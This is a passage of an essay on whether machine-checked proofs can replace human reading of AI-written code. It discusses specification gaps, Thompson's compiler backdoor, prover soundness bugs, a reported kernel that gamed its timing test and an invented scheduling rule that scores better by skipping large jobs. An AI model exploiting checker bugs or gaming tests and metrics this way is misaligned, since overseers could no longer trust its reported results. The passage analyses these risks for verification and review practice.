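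The models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now far behind the best models. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that on SRE-Bench, a set of similar problems, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9%. Newer models probably invent fewer flaws, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether their explanations help a person notice a flaw.

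### Testing an explanation by changing the code

A good explanation should let a reader predict what happens when someone changes the code or its input. Four examples from earlier in this subject's literature have known or easily derived answers:

| Explanation | Change | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm's second kernel is fast because the hardware merges reads | Restore the old index arithmetic | Much slower | About 6.4 times slower |
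| Boehm's fourth kernel is fast because its loop order needs fewer reads | Use the more obvious order | Slower | Equally fast, because the compiler removes the extra reads |
| AlphaDev's shortcut needs the second and third numbers in order | Skip the step that orders them | Some lists come out wrong | Sorting 3, 2, 1 loses the 1 |
| The cumulative product kernel fails on inputs of 1 or more | Use a row of ones | Zeros at the end | All ones, which is correct |

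The second and fourth explanations sound as reasonable as the others, but their predictions fail.

Researchers could turn this into an experiment:

1. An AI system explains a kernel.
2. Someone else then chooses the changes, including some that should have no effect. The AI system doesn't see them, so it can't tailor the explanation to them.
3. One group of readers gets the code and the explanation. A second group gets only the code, and a third gets the code with a plausible but false explanation.
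4. Each reader predicts whether a change will alter the output, introduce a data race or affect the speed, and by roughly how much.
5. The researchers run each changed kernel and score the predictions. They use a race checker as well as output tests.

If the explanation is useful, people who read it should make better predictions than those who saw only the code. If the false explanation helps just as much, the benefit doesn't come from the explanation's description of the kernel. Language models could replace the readers to make the experiment cheaper, but testing whether explanations help human reviewers would still require people.

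## Whether checking can take the place of reading

If nobody can follow a kernel, even with an explanation, a developer may still want to use it because a tool has checked it. The argument for accepting such code has four premises:

1. The specification captures everything that matters about the code.
2. The checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts code that breaks the specification, and people can review everything it assumes.
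3. The checker covers all the code that runs.
4. Reading the code served no purpose that the check doesn't also serve.

If all four are true, people can use code they can't read. Computer scientists argued about proofs of programs long before AI systems wrote code, and most of the objections raised then apply to this code too.

### What the specification leaves out

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) pointed out in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that someone has to write a program's formal specification from an informal idea of what the program should do. A proof can show that the program meets the specification, but not that the specification matches the idea.

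Take lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems, which kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, quotes in full, comes down to this for any data smaller than a gigabyte:

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(\text{data})) = \text{data}$$

On its own, this equation would also hold if both functions returned their input unchanged, so it doesn't guarantee that anything gets smaller. (lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format.)

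*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports a gap of this kind in IronFleet, a system that keeps copies of the same data on several servers. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so IronFleet recognizes repeated requests and carries out each one only once. The researchers disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the system still passed verification. Its developers replied that they knew the specification didn't require the feature. But a search that rewards speed might disable it, since the bookkeeping takes time.

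People can test a specification by breaking the code on purpose and seeing whether the proof fails. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables pieces of code at random. For three functions in IronFleet, the tool needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts, respectively, to find a harmful change that still passed verification. Each such change exposes a requirement missing from the specification, which someone can then add.

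Checking can replace reading more easily for some programs than for others. De Millo and colleagues observed that specifications of algorithms are short and stay the same for decades, while those of billing or scheduling systems are enormous and change all the time. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Most GPU kernels are closer to algorithms, although even for a matrix product, someone has to decide how to handle cases such as NaN and overlapping buffers.

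### Whether to trust the checker

The 1979 paper's main objection was that nobody would read proofs of programs. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians read its proof, use it and rework it. Even with that scrutiny, a faulty proof of the four-color conjecture stood for 11 years. De Millo and colleagues imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line proof, too dull for anyone to check. They doubted that a machine could check it instead, and predicted that an automatic verifier would never accept a real program.

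That prediction was wrong, since today's browsers use formally verified cryptographic code. In a comment on his *Letter to the Editor* about the paper, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport objected that the paper attacked a view of verification that only naive supporters held, though he admitted there were quite a few of them.

People still have to trust the program that checks the proof, and the tools that built it. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how badly this can go wrong with an attack on the Unix operating system:

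1. Thompson changed the C compiler so that, whenever it compiled the login program, it added a secret password that worked for every account. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed.
2. He then added a second change. Whenever the compiler compiled its own source code, it inserted both changes into the result.
3. He compiled this version, installed it, and deleted both changes from the source. From then on, the installed compiler put them back every time it compiled the clean source.

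The source code of both programs now showed no sign of the attack. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect users from a tool they can't trust. This is as much a problem for reading as for proofs. According to thaliaarchi's *Trusting Trust*, Thompson carried out the attack inside his own organization. A colleague caught it because the compiled program grew by one byte each time it compiled itself.

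A second, unrelated tool is a good defense against a compromised one. A note in an annotated copy of Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* points to one such check. The user compiles the suspect compiler's source with a different compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and its output is reproducible, the final binary should match, bit for bit, the one the suspect compiler produces from that source.

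Proof assistants can use the same idea. Lean relies on a small core program to check its proofs, and Lean (2026) lists several independent replacements for it, including two written in Rust. These replacements are useful because the core has bugs. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two that let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted. Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to help find the one described in Lean's notes for version 4.32.1 (2026). Ramana Kumar found the other, which an independent checker called nanoda did not have, according to Lean's notes for version 4.32.2 (2026). But Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda.

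Bugs like these seem to do little harm in ordinary use. In a mailing-list discussion with Schmalz, Kumar and colleagues, Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote that he had never seen one spoil a piece of work, though he had often seen unrealistic models and irrelevant properties do so. According to the newsletter Computer Things, prover bugs are much rarer than other causes of failure. But this experience comes mostly from people who wanted their theorems to be true. An AI system that earns a reward whenever the checker accepts its proof might look for such bugs, as other systems have looked for flaws in tests.

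Some loopholes are easy to close without reading the proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a very short Lean "proof" of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The short proof uses a feature called `native_decide`, which makes the result depend on Lean's compiler as well as on its core. A standard command lists the assumptions behind any theorem, including this dependence on the compiler, so a script can reject the proof.

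Fonseca and colleagues found more mundane failures in verification tools. IronFleet's build tool read the verifier's output only as far as the first message. If the underlying prover crashed, the crash message came later, so the tool reported success and would have built any program. Developers can guard against this by regularly giving the checker a claim that they know is false.

### Code that the proof does not cover

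Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet and two other distributed systems with machine-checked proofs, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's did not require the servers to ignore repeated requests |
| Verification tools | 3 | The build tool reported success after a crash |
| Code connecting the proved part to the network, disk and other resources | 11 | A crash while saving could destroy the old copy of the data before the new one was complete |
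| Proved protocols | 0 | |

The protocols are the rules that keep the servers in agreement, and they are notoriously hard to program. Users and developers of four widely used systems without proofs reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. Those systems are larger and have far more users, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the proofs do seem to have worked where they applied. Most of the 16 bugs were in a few hundred lines of connecting code, and the researchers' testing tools could detect 13 of them.

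lean-zip had the same pattern. kirancodes had a Claude agent attack it with more than 105 million automatically generated inputs, without telling the agent that the code had proofs. The agent found no memory errors in the proved code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. The unproved part that reads ZIP files trusted whatever size a file claimed to have, so a file of 156 bytes could make the program run out of memory.

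The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. The largest 64-bit number is 2⁶⁴ − 1, and adding 24 to it wraps around to 23. The runtime could therefore reserve 23 bytes and then read far more data into them. The proofs for lean-zip assumed that the runtime was correct.

Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, argued that no proof can guarantee how a running program will behave. People can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process. One of the many angry replies, *Editorial Process Verification*, denied that verification had ever promised an absolute guarantee. But Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had taken the kind of position Fetzer attacked. Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, quotes him as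 writing that pure deduction from a program's text could in principle reveal all the consequences of running it.

Barwise answered in 1989 that a proof concerns a mathematical model of the computer, much as an engineer's calculation concerns a model of a bridge. The result applies to the real machine as far as the model fits it, and people have to establish the fit by experiment. AWS does this kind of experiment when it runs random instructions on both its processor model and a real chip.

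Fetzer's objection is a reason to keep testing, but not a reason to prefer reading, since a reader also studies the program's text, not the physical process. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, asked a developer of seL4, a verified operating system core, what his team still tests. His answer included the proof's assumptions, configurations without proofs, speed, and whether the interface does what its designers intended.

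Coverage is a bigger problem for GPU kernels than for any of these systems. Racer could not run one in five of the production kernels its developers tried, and a proof about PTX does not cover the translation to machine code.

### What else people read code for

Even a perfect proof of correctness would leave other reasons to read the code.

**Debugging.** A proved program can still fail in production. A Verdi server crashed when another server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. Fonseca and colleagues traced the crash to a function that Verdi's tools had generated from proved code. The function called itself once for every missing request until it ran out of stack space, which the proof did not limit. It is a few lines long, so the cause is easy to see once someone looks there. The same fault in thousands of lines of scheduled assembly would probably take much longer to find.

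Engineers can also replace a GPU kernel with its reference implementation and see whether the problem disappears. This locates the fault without anyone reading the kernel, but it doesn't explain it. No study seems to have compared how long people take to debug readable and unreadable versions of the same proved program.

**Moving to new hardware.** De Millo and colleagues saw no reason to think that a proof would still hold after a change of even one line. Redoing a proof is less of a burden when AI systems write it. For each new language, Zhang and colleagues reuse LARK's model of memory and threads and define only the language's operations. They have done this for PTX, CUDA and AMD's HIP. But new GPUs get much of their speed from new instructions, and someone has to define these before LARK can verify a kernel that uses them. Checking is therefore weakest just after new hardware arrives,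 when developers most need to rewrite their kernels.

Human reading does not reliably catch security flaws. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's coding agent to find several serious flaws in Linux, including one that had gone unnoticed for 23 years in code that anyone could read. AI reviewers also miss bugs. Category's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that formal verification of parts of a blockchain found bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed, although the company is describing its own work.

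Readers can still notice dangers that nobody thought to specify, such as the missing stack canaries in some of Claude Opus 4's assembly programs.

Engineers can't learn from a passed check what idea made a kernel fast, and they may want to use that idea elsewhere. De Millo and colleagues quote a similar point about proofs from the mathematicians known as Bourbaki, who held that nobody understands a proof merely by verifying each step.

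zkSecurity, whose blog describes machine code with Lean proofs, suggests that reading such proofs is becoming an obsolete skill, because coding agents can explain them. That may turn out to be right, but nobody has shown that these explanations are good enough for optimized kernels. In any case, a team that wants to learn a technique can study one kernel closely and leave the rest unread.

METR's staff read solutions that were suspiciously fast and found an early case of a kernel gaming its test. Martínez and Sorensen argue that some weaknesses of tests are unavoidable when the model writing the code is adversarial, so AI-written kernels should come with proofs. A proof stops a kernel from returning wrong answers for the inputs the proof covers, but it doesn't stop the kernel from doing work that the timer misses or from violating requirements that the specification omits. Martínez and Sorensen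 reviewed every solution even when they had proofs.

### Regenerating code instead of maintaining it

One could reply to several of these concerns that people don't need to maintain code that a machine can easily replace. When something changes, they could edit the specification and have an AI system write a new kernel and prove it correct. BoringSSL's developers have already done something similar with their elliptic-curve code.

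Formal proofs can now be produced quickly enough that checking code could plausibly take the place of reading it. Cook estimates in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that people would have needed 132,800 hours to turn a 166-page mathematics paper from OpenAI into a formal proof. OpenAI did it in 17 hours, which Cook describes as a cost reduction of four orders of magnitude. The comparison is rough, because it sets hours of human labor against elapsed time on an unknown number of computers, and because Cook had to guess how much harder a research paper is than a textbook. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, the change is still very large.

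Regenerating a kernel doesn't help when the specification is incomplete, because the new kernel can meet the same specification and fail in a different way. It can also differ from the old one wherever the specification allows a choice, such as the order of additions, which affects rounding. If another program depends on the old rounding, replacing one correct kernel with another can break it. Developers who regenerate kernels need to rerun their tests of the whole system each time, and they still have to maintain the specification, the checker and the model of the GPU.

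### A matrix kernel and a scheduling rule

Two invented cases show how much depends on the specification. In one, an AI system writes a 3,000-line PTX kernel that multiplies two matrices of 16-bit numbers. The specification fixes the matrices' sizes, the largest permitted rounding error and the treatment of NaN. It also requires that the input and output buffers don't overlap and that the kernel changes nothing except its output. The developer has proofs that the kernel matches the reference in exact arithmetic, has no data races and stays within its memory, and has tested the rounding and measured the speed separately.

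The argument for accepting unreadable code is strong here. The main gaps are the rounding, which the developer has only tested, and the translation from PTX to machine code. If the model that uses the kernel doesn't work as expected, an engineer can switch back to cuBLAS and compare the results.

Keeping that option also guards against what De Millo and colleagues call the Titanic effect, in which people remove safeguards because they believe a system can't fail. Their example is Euclid, a programming language whose designers made no special provision for handling errors because they expected every program to have a proof.

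In the other case, an AI system writes a rule that decides which waiting job a computer should run next. A checker can prove that the rule never exceeds the computer's memory and never runs a job twice. Nobody has a formula for a good schedule, so the developer simulates a day with each rule and scores it by the average wait of only the jobs that start.

Suppose that under the old rule nine small jobs wait 2 minutes each and one large job waits 52. The average is 7 minutes. The new rule contains this line:

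```python
if job.memory_gb > 48: continue
```

The new rule skips the large job every time. Only the nine small jobs start, so the average falls to 2 minutes. The rule has every property that the checker can prove, and it gets a better score.

An engineer who reads that line will probably ask what happens to large jobs. The team can then require every job to start within an hour and test new rules against that requirement. Monitoring the real system would reveal the problem too, but only after someone's job had failed to run.
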